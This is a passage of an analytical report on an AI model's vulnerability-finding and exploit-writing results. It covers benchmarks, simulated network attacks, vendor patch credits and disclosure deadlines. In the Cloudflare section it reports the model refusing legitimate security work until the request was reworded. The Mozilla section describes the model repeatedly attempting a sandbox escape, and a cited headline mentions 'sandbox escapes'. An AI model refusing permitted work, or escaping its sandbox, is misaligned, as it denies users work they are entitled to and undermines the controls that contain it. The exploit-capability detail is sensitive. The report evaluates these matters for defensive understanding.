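Maintainers disagreed with the model more often. In September, Garrity compared the model's and maintainers' ratings for ledger findings that had both. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, so maintainers upheld at most 56% of the model's high or critical ratings. Garrity didn't report the number of findings, so the precision of these percentages is hard to judge.

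Echo found a similar pattern in a small group of 27 flaws with CVE records, as Help Net Security reported. It compared the model's ratings with those of maintainers and independent scorers:

| Severity | Model | Maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Only one of the model's eight critical ratings held. The two sides disagreed on 14 of the 27 flaws, and the model's rating was too high in 13 of those cases. In the other case, the model underrated a flaw in jq, a tool for processing data files.

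In one case, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical and described an attacker interfering with other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10, or low, because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about.

The model rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical, an outside firm rated it high, and the maintainers settled on medium. An attacker needed a credential with full control of the system and could use the flaw only to read data.

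### Why maintainers gave lower ratings

Anthropic says on its November dashboard that the gap arises because maintainers often apply severity rules specific to their project, which the model doesn't have access to when it rates a flaw. Maintainers also know how people normally install the software, who holds which credentials and which parts an outsider can reach. The Temporal and MinIO cases fit this explanation well, but they are only two cases, and neither Anthropic nor Echo has shown how much of the overall gap it accounts for.

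Anthropic adds that the outside firms' ratings tend to be lower than the model's because the firms take project-specific rules into account. If they did this fully, they should mostly agree with the maintainers. The MinIO case suggests that they account for only some of the context.

The two comparisons also cover different findings. Maintainers rate only some findings, usually in a published advisory, while the firms' ratings cover many flaws that are still secret. Some findings that maintainers rated may have gone straight to the project without a firm's review. Maintainers are less likely to publish an advisory for a bug they consider trivial, so the flaws they rate may be more serious than average. In that case, maintainers would disagree with the model even more often if they rated every finding.

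The raters may not have used the same scale. Many security workers calculate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns answers to questions such as "does the attacker need an account?" into a score from 0 to 10. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* criticised the company for publishing severity levels without those answers. Without them, readers can't tell whether ratings differ because the model got the flaw wrong or because it applied a different standard.

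Both groups of human raters have some stake in the ratings, since Anthropic pays the firms and a project may prefer not to call its own flaw critical. The fairest test would compare all three ratings for the same findings. Until someone publishes that comparison, the maintainer's rating is usually the better guide to the danger in practice, because the maintainer knows the software best. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic would also generally defer to the maintainer in a disagreement about severity.

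### Which figure to use

Each of these figures is useful for a different question:

| Question about a finding | Most relevant figure |
|---|---|
| Is it real? | 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates that firms reviewed, for all Claude models |
| Is it serious? | 62.4% of the 1,752 top-rated candidates checked by May; for flaws that maintainers have rated, 51.3% |
| Is it new? | No published rate |
| Is it worth fixing? | The number of patches, as a minimum |

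A true positive rate doesn't measure how many findings were new, because it includes bugs that somebody had already reported. In September, Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, though the model may have found some of those before the patch.

Anthropic considers patches a more reliable sign than true positives that a flaw was worth fixing, though patches take a long time to appear. A patch shows that a maintainer thought the bug deserved some work, but the bug may still be minor, since maintainers also fix minor bugs when the repair is easy. A report can also be useful before there is a patch, because a volunteer maintainer may agree that the flaw is serious but not have had time to fix it.

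## Controlled tests of the model and comparisons with other models

In controlled tests, Mythos Preview was much better than earlier Claude models at turning known flaws into working exploits, and usually better than its closest rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The tests are less clear about whether it was also much better at finding flaws, the ability behind the claim of thousands of zero-days. The security company AISLE challenged Anthropic on this point within two days of the launch, reporting that small, cheap public models could recognise two of the published flaws when it showed them the relevant code.

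### Anthropic's own tests

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 had found these flaws, and Firefox 148 fixed all of them. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts.

The 181 successes are individual attempts rather than different flaws. The researchers also ran the engine without the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. An exploit that worked in this test would therefore not have been enough to take over the computer of someone using the complete browser.

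In another test, which was closer to a real search, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. It graded the worst crash on five levels, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many as either Opus 4.6 or the smaller Sonnet 4.6. It reached the highest level on ten targets, while neither older model got past the third level.

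Mythos Preview succeeded in only ten of about 7,000 runs, but all ten targets were fully patched, so it was exploiting flaws that no available update had fixed. Its lead over the older models was much larger at the top of the scale than at the bottom, because they could cause many crashes but could hardly ever turn one into an attack.

In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The test used 12 contracts with flaws that became public after the training data of all the tested models ended. Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw in every contract, stealing a simulated $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. This is better evidence that the model can find flaws than the Firefox test, although 12 contracts is a small sample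 and Anthropic compared only its own models.

In June, Anthropic returned to known vulnerabilities in Xiao, Abbott and colleagues' *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model could now exploit newly disclosed flaws in hours instead of weeks. That leaves users less time to install a patch.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

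The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed and ran its own tests, so its results depend less on Anthropic than most other results do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker who already has access to the network must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

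AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Attempts completed, out of 10 | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |

The research organisation Epoch AI identified the newer version as the one that Project Glasswing participants received on 7 April. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explained that some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for the earlier version. But with only ten attempts each, a difference between three and six successes could easily be chance.

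AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize a model for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw. Both authors work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd. They selected 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, they gave the model a description and the patch that fixed it, and left V8's usual defences on. An automatic checker then recorded which of 16 abilities the model demonstrated, from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's commands.

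Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. In the same set-up, none of the eight public models achieved it on any flaw, though GPT-5.5 did on one when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool.

Some accounts give Mythos Preview 21 successes instead of 18. Lee and Brumley also ran a variant in which the test program sometimes told the model to keep going or to finish up, and the model exploited 16 flaws in that variant. Cheng and colleagues got 21 by counting every flaw it exploited in either variant. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the public leaderboard also credited GPT-5.5 with exploiting two flaws, one more than the paper did.

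Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run in the main set-up, four times as much as GPT-5.5. The total for three runs on each of the 41 flaws comes to about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw the model exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

Because the flaws were public, the models may have been trained on descriptions of them. That is unlikely to explain at least one case, in which Mythos Preview carried out an approach that Lee and another expert had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the approach. Bugcrowd judged the model to be less capable than the very best human experts but more capable than most security researchers who attempt this kind of target.

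Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. Anthropic also says it supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more varied benchmark of 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The academic authors designed it, and co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped with some of the experiments. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into an exploit. The researchers switched off standard defences for the main test, then repeated the successful attempts with the defences on.

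| Successful exploits | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520 flaws) | 107 | 71 | 12 |
| V8 (185 flaws) | 38 | 27 | 2 |
| Linux kernel (193 flaws) | 12 | 22 | 1 |
| Total (898 flaws) | 157 | 120 | 15 |
| Still successful with defences on | 45 | 21 | 0 |
| Successes through any flaw, defences off | 226 | 210 | 36 |

Mythos Preview had the highest total but was behind GPT-5.5 on the Linux kernel. The last row includes attempts in which a model took control through a different flaw from the one it was given, and the two leading models were almost equal by that count. These attempts also suggest that both models could find flaws nobody had pointed out to them, although Wang and colleagues noted that the models might already have had information about some flaws in old software.

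Mythos Preview's score of 157 out of 898 understates what it could do, because many of the flaws cannot lead to code execution. The researchers who built the benchmark told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of them can, which would put the model's success rate on those flaws at about 25% to 29%. When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two, whereas Opus 4.6 had levelled off within 30 minutes.

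The comparison with GPT-5.5 was not perfectly even. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials, and Wang and colleagues reported that the model had an extra file of instructions. Cheng and colleagues wrote that all models received identical prompts, but this seems to be a mistake. Only a Claude model judged whether Mythos Preview had used the intended flaw, while both a Claude model and an OpenAI model judged this for GPT-5.5.

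The choice of judge probably mattered little. Human experts checked a sample and found that the Claude judge had wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be errors, far fewer than its lead of 37. The effect of the extra instructions is harder to estimate.

### Newer models

In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model than Mythos Preview and modestly better on cybersecurity tests. On CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks by the security company Irregular, Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

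Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. In its system card, Anthropic reported that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. It also substantially outperformed another recent model, Claude Opus 5, on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and the Firefox and open-source tests. Anthropic released the same model to the public as Fable 5.1. Its safeguards block many hacking tasks but allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities, which is part of the ability Anthropic had restricted in April.

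Anthropic presented the newest version, Mythos 5.2 (9 November), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company reported a further improvement in finding vulnerabilities.

### AISLE's tests with small models

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so it competes with Anthropic. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, accepted that Anthropic's results were real but argued that Anthropic had exaggerated how much they depended on a restricted model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested other models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, many of them "open-weights" models, which anyone can download and run.

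Fort gave the models the faulty function from each operating system, often with hints about what to consider, rather than asking them to search the whole system. They answered without tools or the ability to run code. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully and another came close, but the other six missed important parts, and one of those declared the code secure.

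Fort also gave more than 25 models a short piece of harmless code that looks vulnerable. Several small models correctly judged it safe, while many larger and more expensive ones did not. The small model that did best on the OpenBSD flaw got this exercise wrong. He concluded that ability in security is "jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the patch. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions:

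| Version of the function | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With the flaw | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Patched | 6 of 18 | 12 false alarms |

Only one of the six models was right every time. Three others reported a vulnerability in all six of their runs, whether or not the code had one, so their perfect score on the faulty version is weak evidence of skill. The models did more than guess, however, since they also identified the specific error.

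### Recognising a flaw and finding one

A commenter on the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. Whoever selects the faulty function has already done much of the search, and any hint about the type of error makes the task even easier.

False alarms also matter far more in a whole project. Suppose a program has 1,000 sound functions and one faulty one, and a model always recognises the fault but also wrongly flags one sound function in ten. It will produce 101 reports, of which 100 are wrong. The false-alarm rate in Fort's test was two in three, but that test used newly patched functions, which closely resemble faulty ones, so the rate on ordinary code may be lower.

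An independent developer ran a more realistic test in May and described it in *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*. For each of nine flaws that Anthropic attributed to Mythos Preview, the developer gave other models the whole project and told them which file to review but not what to look for. Several models could identify all nine flaws when the developer pointed them directly at each one. Without that help, the best models that completed the test found only four. One of them was Gemma 4, a small open-weights model from Google, though it had extra attempts because of technical failures.

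This test is good evidence that recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, but not that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws. The developer ran most models only once per flaw and did not run Mythos Preview at all. Mythos Preview had already found all nine flaws, perhaps after many attempts, as with the roughly 1,000 runs on OpenBSD.

### AISLE's case for the search system

Fort had acknowledged most of these limits in his original report. He described the results as an upper bound on the models' performance in a fully autonomous search and did not claim that small models could do the whole process alone. He mainly argued that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He used "the system" to mean the software and expertise used to choose which code to examine, check the model's answers, remove false alarms and prepare a fix. In his view, a good system gives a model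 small, relevant pieces of code, much as his tests did, and cheap models can make up for lower ability by examining far more code.

Anthropic searched file by file and filtered the reports, which partly supports him. But it is harder to find an error in a whole file without a hint than in a single function with one.

The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* criticised AISLE for giving the models so much context. In a discussion of the essay, Fort replied that its author was confusing "toy experiments" with AISLE's full system, which he said had found zero-days in heavily tested software such as curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. Fort had earlier credited that system with more than 180 externally validated CVE records in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including all 12 flaws in one OpenSSL security release.

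AISLE's record is strong evidence that people could find serious zero-days with AI before Mythos Preview and without access to it. It is weaker evidence that small models are enough, because AISLE's system uses both proprietary models and open-source ones that the company has trained further, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). To separate the model's contribution from the system's, somebody would have to run the same system on the same projects with different models and an equal budget.

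Fort conceded a larger advantage to Mythos Preview on exploits. The open models could discuss how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest part, though some proposed plausible alternatives. He thought the gap would probably narrow if the models had tools, but did not test this.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and also drew separate conclusions about writing exploits and finding flaws. It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws that was hard enough to separate the leading models. The number of reported vulnerabilities had risen sharply since April, but so had spending on finding them. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding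 flaws probably lay largely in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

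## What software vendors and operators reported

Software vendors' public records confirm part of Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The best confirmation comes from Mozilla, which credits Mythos Preview by name with finding 271 flaws fixed in one Firefox release. Apple, Microsoft and FreeBSD have credited researchers working with "Claude", without specifying the version. Google fixed even more flaws in Chrome, but described this as the work of its own AI system and did not mention Anthropic.

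### Who credited Anthropic

Vendors usually name the person who reported a flaw when they publish the fix. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5* (2026), the notes for an update of 11 May, credits Anthropic on two flaws. Apple credits a kernel flaw to Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". It credits a flaw in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, to Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, both lead authors of Anthropic's technical account, "with Claude". According to Expert Insights' *Apple Ships WebKit Fixes Early* (2026), Apple credited the same pair with another WebKit flaw on 29 June, along with three flaws found with OpenAI's Codex.

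CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge* quotes a Microsoft statement that one of the 163 flaws fixed on 14 April was credited to an Anthropic researcher using Claude. The statement doesn't specify whether the flaw was in Windows or in another product covered by the release, such as Office.

| Product | Public credit | Date in 2026 | Mythos Preview named? |
|---|---|---|---|
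| Windows | One flaw in a Microsoft release, product not stated | 14 April | Unknown |
| Apple's systems | Kernel flaw CVE-2026-28952, to Calif with Claude and Anthropic | 11 May | No |
| Linux | Futex flaw CVE-2026-31554, to Carlini | 2 April | No |
| FreeBSD | Three flaws, to Carlini using Claude | 26 March and 21 April | No |
| OpenBSD | None in the patch notice | 25 March | No |
| Firefox | Three CVE records, to Anthropic; 271 other fixes attributed in Mozilla's blog | 21 April for the 271 | Yes, in the blog |
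| Chrome | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safari | WebKit flaws CVE-2026-28942 and CVE-2026-43715, to Nasr and Carlini with Claude | 11 May and 29 June | No |
| Edge | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The unknown cells are weak evidence against Anthropic, because Google and Microsoft received the model to search their own code, and a vendor that finds its own flaw has no outside researcher to credit. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notes for Chrome 151, lists its first entries only as "Reported by Google", which would be true whichever model Google had used. Edge is built on the same code as Chrome, so many flaws in one browser are also in the other.

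The credits also give little information about how dangerous the flaws were. Apple warned that its kernel flaw could let an app crash the system and that the WebKit flaw of 11 May could crash a browser process. This evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's researchers found flaws in Apple's software with Claude, but not the stronger claim that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for every major browser.

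Calif provided some evidence of an exploit on a Mac. Engadget's *Security researchers, aided by Anthropic's Mythos, claim to have breached macOS* reports that Calif's researchers used Mythos Preview to find flaws and help develop an attack that takes control of the computer. The model found the flaws quickly because they were familiar types. MacTrast noted that Apple had not said whether it had patched this attack, so the kernel flaw credited to Calif may be a different one.

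### Mozilla's 271 fixes

Mozilla began working with Anthropic before Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic sent Mozilla an initial set of flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, and the collaboration led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing systems. It ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on its own virtual machine and assigned to one file. The model had to write a test that reproduced each suspected bug, which removed many false alarms. Mozilla had tried finding bugs with older models such as GPT-4, but those had only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be practical.

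When Anthropic provided an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla could put it into the same system. Mozilla announced on 21 April, in *The zero-days are numbered*, that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in this first evaluation.

Anthropic presented the rise from 22 to 271 as evidence of the new model's ability, but Mozilla had also changed its methods, so the comparison is not a controlled test. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement to both more capable models and much better ways of using them. The 22 bugs also understate Opus 4.6's contribution, because the early work led to dozens of additional fixes in later updates, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

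Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 each in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The monthly total had therefore more than doubled before the Mythos Preview fixes arrived, though the April increase was larger. Mozilla's developers wrote that a better model improved every stage, from finding a bug to explaining its effects.

Mozilla said it had found no type or complexity of flaw that humans could find and Mythos Preview could not. It also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The first claim is about kinds of flaws and does not mean the model found every bug. Outsiders reported 41 of the security bugs Mozilla fixed in April, and fuzzing and other older methods found dozens more.

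Mozilla had redesigned part of Firefox to block a known way of escaping the sandbox, and later saw in its logs that the model had repeatedly tried that approach without success. This is useful evidence about defences because Mozilla's search included the sandbox, unlike Anthropic's laboratory test on Firefox.

Mozilla has an interest in making Firefox look secure, and Anthropic gave it early access to the model. But publishing 271 flaws in its own product is unflattering, and outsiders can inspect the fixes because Firefox's code is open. Mozilla also released a dozen of the underlying bug reports early, although it normally keeps such reports private for several months. It described the selection as "somewhat arbitrary", so the dozen are not a representative sample.

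### How Mozilla counted and rated the bugs

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. A moderate flaw would be just as serious if it did not require the victim to take unusual and complex steps. A low rating covers minor problems, such as a harmless crash. Mozilla rated none of the bugs critical, but it makes no technical distinction between high and critical, and reserves the critical label for flaws that are already public or that attackers are using.

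Mozilla rates a bug high if tools such as AddressSanitizer detect certain kinds of memory error, on the assumption that a skilled attacker might be able to use it. It generally doesn't build exploits to test how dangerous a bug is, because it prefers to spend the time fixing bugs. An attacker would usually have to chain such a bug with others to take over Firefox, so the 180 high ratings do not mean that Mythos Preview could take over the browser in 180 ways.

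The 271 bugs do not have separate CVE records because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally into a few shared ones. Firefox 150 had three such records, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Their total of 316 is higher than 271 because they also include bugs that Mozilla found with other models, by fuzzing or by hand. Mozilla pointed out that some browser makers don't assign CVE numbers to internally found bugs at all.

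Mozilla also explained where the 423 security fixes in April came from. It said that the last 111 split "roughly in third", so three of these figures are approximate:

| How the bug was found | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

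By this count, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 bugs, or 73%. In April, Mozilla wrote that the defects in software are finite and that defenders could soon find them all. In May, it acknowledged that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs in Firefox.

### Larger patch releases

In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team reported even larger numbers, with 1,072 security fixes in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put the year's total at over 1,800 by late July.

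The surge in fixes began in April, which fits the launch of Mythos Preview, but Google's explanation begins with events before then. In early 2026 it built a bug-finding system around its own model, Gemini, and the system found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. By March, Google had also received more bug reports than in all of 2025. It later adapted the system to work with other companies' models, which it did not name. Gemini competes with Claude, so Google has a commercial reason to emphasise its own model. Its account neither confirms nor rules out that Mythos Preview found some of the 1,072 flaws.

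Microsoft was also reluctant to credit any one model. Dustin Childs of the security company TrendAI thought Microsoft's large April patch release was probably related to AI, partly because reports to TrendAI's own programme had tripled. Microsoft told CRN that the release did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries. A month later, Microsoft wrote in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that AI had helped to find many of the flaws and that the company expected releases "to continue trending larger for some time". It added that the trend was "not driven by any one model or any one change".

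Anthropic quoted the first remark in its May update on Project Glasswing but left out the second. In its note, Microsoft mentions its own AI scanning system but not Anthropic or Mythos Preview. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026) reports that the system found 16 of the flaws fixed that month. Microsoft sells security products and directed customers to them at the end of the note, so it too has an interest in how people understand the increase.

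The Record's *Microsoft’s massive Patch Tuesday releases continue as AI reshapes bug discovery* gives monthly totals of 137 flaws in May, 206 in June, 622 in July and 419 in August. In July, Microsoft's total for the year passed its previous full-year record of about 1,250. Microsoft also stopped listing each CVE in its monthly summary, so outsiders must search the underlying data to see who found each flaw.

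The claims about Palo Alto Networks and Oracle come from Anthropic, which wrote that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic did not give the number of patches behind either comparison or the number of flaws Mythos Preview had found. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and was a launch partner. Oracle sells databases and cloud services to customers who want to hear that it fixes flaws quickly.

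### Cloudflare and the partners' total

In the same update, Anthropic reported that about 50 Project Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Anthropic first attributes the total to "we and our approximately 50 partners", which could include its own open-source findings, but later attributes it to the partners alone. The second version fits better with its statement that most partners had found hundreds each, since 10,000 flaws across 50 partners is an average of 200.

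Anthropic did not list each partner's total or explain who had checked the severity ratings. Its one detailed example was Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites. Anthropic wrote that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

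Cloudflare published its account, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), four days earlier and included none of those figures. It ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its code repositories and found the model's reports clearer than those of other models, with fewer vague warnings and better instructions for reproducing a bug. Other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but usually failed to combine them into a working attack. This agrees with the controlled tests, in which Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in writing exploits.

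Cloudflare also said false alarms are a serious problem in AI bug-hunting generally. It deliberately set its system to over-report, then had a second AI agent try to disprove each finding. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on whether one counts before or after this check, and Anthropic did not specify which it meant.

False alarms were more common in code written in languages such as C and C++. This is compatible with Carlini and colleagues' view that memory errors are easy to verify. A tool can confirm an error that the model triggers, but the model may suspect many others that it never triggers.

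The model sometimes refused legitimate security work and then agreed when Cloudflare worded the same request differently. A search may therefore find nothing because the model refused to do the work, even if the code has vulnerabilities.

Most of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs will probably never appear in public records, because Cloudflare can fix its own services without asking customers to install anything. Its engineers know the code, which makes its account valuable, but the company also sells website protection. It argued that faster patching was not enough, recommended placing defences in front of applications, and noted that its products do this.

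### Installing the fixes

Anthropic wrote in May that "patched software is being rolled out much more quickly", citing the larger releases from Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Oracle. Those examples concern how many fixes vendors produce, but don't show how quickly customers install them. A larger release may also take longer to test.

Google can triage, fix, test and release an urgent Chrome fix in one to two days, although ordinary fixes typically take weeks to reach most users. Chrome downloads updates automatically, but users are not protected until they restart the browser, and many people put that off. Google did not publish how long users wait to restart. It began testing two security releases a week and is developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. Since Chrome 150, the Mac version has restarted by itself when an update is ready and no windows are open.

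Companies face a harder choice, because a faulty update can stop their business. Cloudflare spoke to more than one security team that aimed to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. If testing an update takes a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping the test. Cloudflare warned that the bugs this lets through tend to be worse than the ones being fixed. When it let a model write patches, a few fixed the original flaw but "quietly" broke something else.

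Waiting to install patches is also risky, as Calif showed by building a FreeBSD exploit three days after the patch. In August, however, The Record reported that nobody had yet observed widespread attacks using the surge of newly found flaws.

### The November outages

A series of technical failures in November 2026 made hurried patching a public issue. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported on them for the Associated Press:

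| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Stated link to patching AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Failure during a server upgrade, involving a hidden defect in an earlier network fix | None |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Malfunction in its network | None |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage, no further cause given | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting internal hardware systems | None |
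| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | None |
| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue | None |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance | Yes, by the director of national intelligence |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that these outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its failure. It did not explain the purpose of the network fix, which may have been a security patch, but no public evidence shows this. The same applies to Apple's internal update.

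The NSA outage has the only documented link. In October, authorities had warned of serious flaws, found with the help of AI, in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after organisations installed the PHP patches, including at the NSA. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since administrators often install patches during planned maintenance, but the NSA has not published a technical explanation. Grantham-Philips and colleagues do not name the AI model that helped to find the PHP flaws, so there is no basis for blaming Mythos Preview for the outage.

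## How disclosure and patching proceeded

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes and argued that repairs had stalled. Its figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, which lists far fewer flaws as fixed than Anthropic's dashboard does. VulnCheck also knew of attacks exploiting only two of the 442 CVEs it credited to Anthropic, though there are several possible explanations for the low number.

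### From candidate to publication

One of the six outside security firms can triage a candidate, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic can also report a candidate directly, without a firm's check. According to the dashboard in May, maintainers had requested all of these direct reports, but by November Anthropic listed a maintainer's request as only one of the reasons for reporting directly.

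A finding counts as acknowledged once the maintainer has replied to the report, whatever the reply was. It counts as patched once a fix has landed after the report. The maintainer decides whether to also publish an advisory. Anthropic publishes the finding last, naming the project in the ledger when the disclosure window closes.

The Botan flaw had a fix ten days after the report, but most findings have not got nearly that far.

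Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as "disclosed" once the company has told the maintainer, even if the public doesn't know about it yet. Most of the 5,087 flaws counted this way were still secret in November.

### The deadlines in force at launch

Under the policy that applied throughout 2026, Anthropic aimed to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. If a patch came sooner, Anthropic generally waited 45 days after the patch before releasing the full technical details. For example, if Anthropic reported a flaw on 1 March and the maintainer never fixed it, the deadline was 30 May. If the maintainer released a patch on 1 April, the full details were due around 16 May.

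The disclosure deadline had several exceptions. A maintainer who was making progress could ask for 14 more days. If attackers were already using a flaw, the target was seven days. Anthropic also reserved the right to change a deadline in unusual circumstances.

Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who has followed the ledger since its launch, complained in June that the policy was contradictory. In one sentence, Anthropic promised details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but in another it promised to wait 45 days after the patch. The policy probably means that Anthropic may share some information as soon as a patch is out but holds back the full technical account. It doesn't define the difference between the two, and the revised version for 2027 keeps both sentences.

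The deadline runs from when Anthropic reports a flaw, not from when the model finds it, so a candidate awaiting review has no deadline even if it later proves critical. In November, nearly 33,000 candidates had not been reported, though some of those will be false alarms or duplicates.

Anthropic did not always meet the deadlines. Garrity counted ten unpublished findings that had already passed 90 days by early June, and another 168 that were due to do so within a month. The ledger then had no substantial update until around the start of September.

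### The dashboard from May to November

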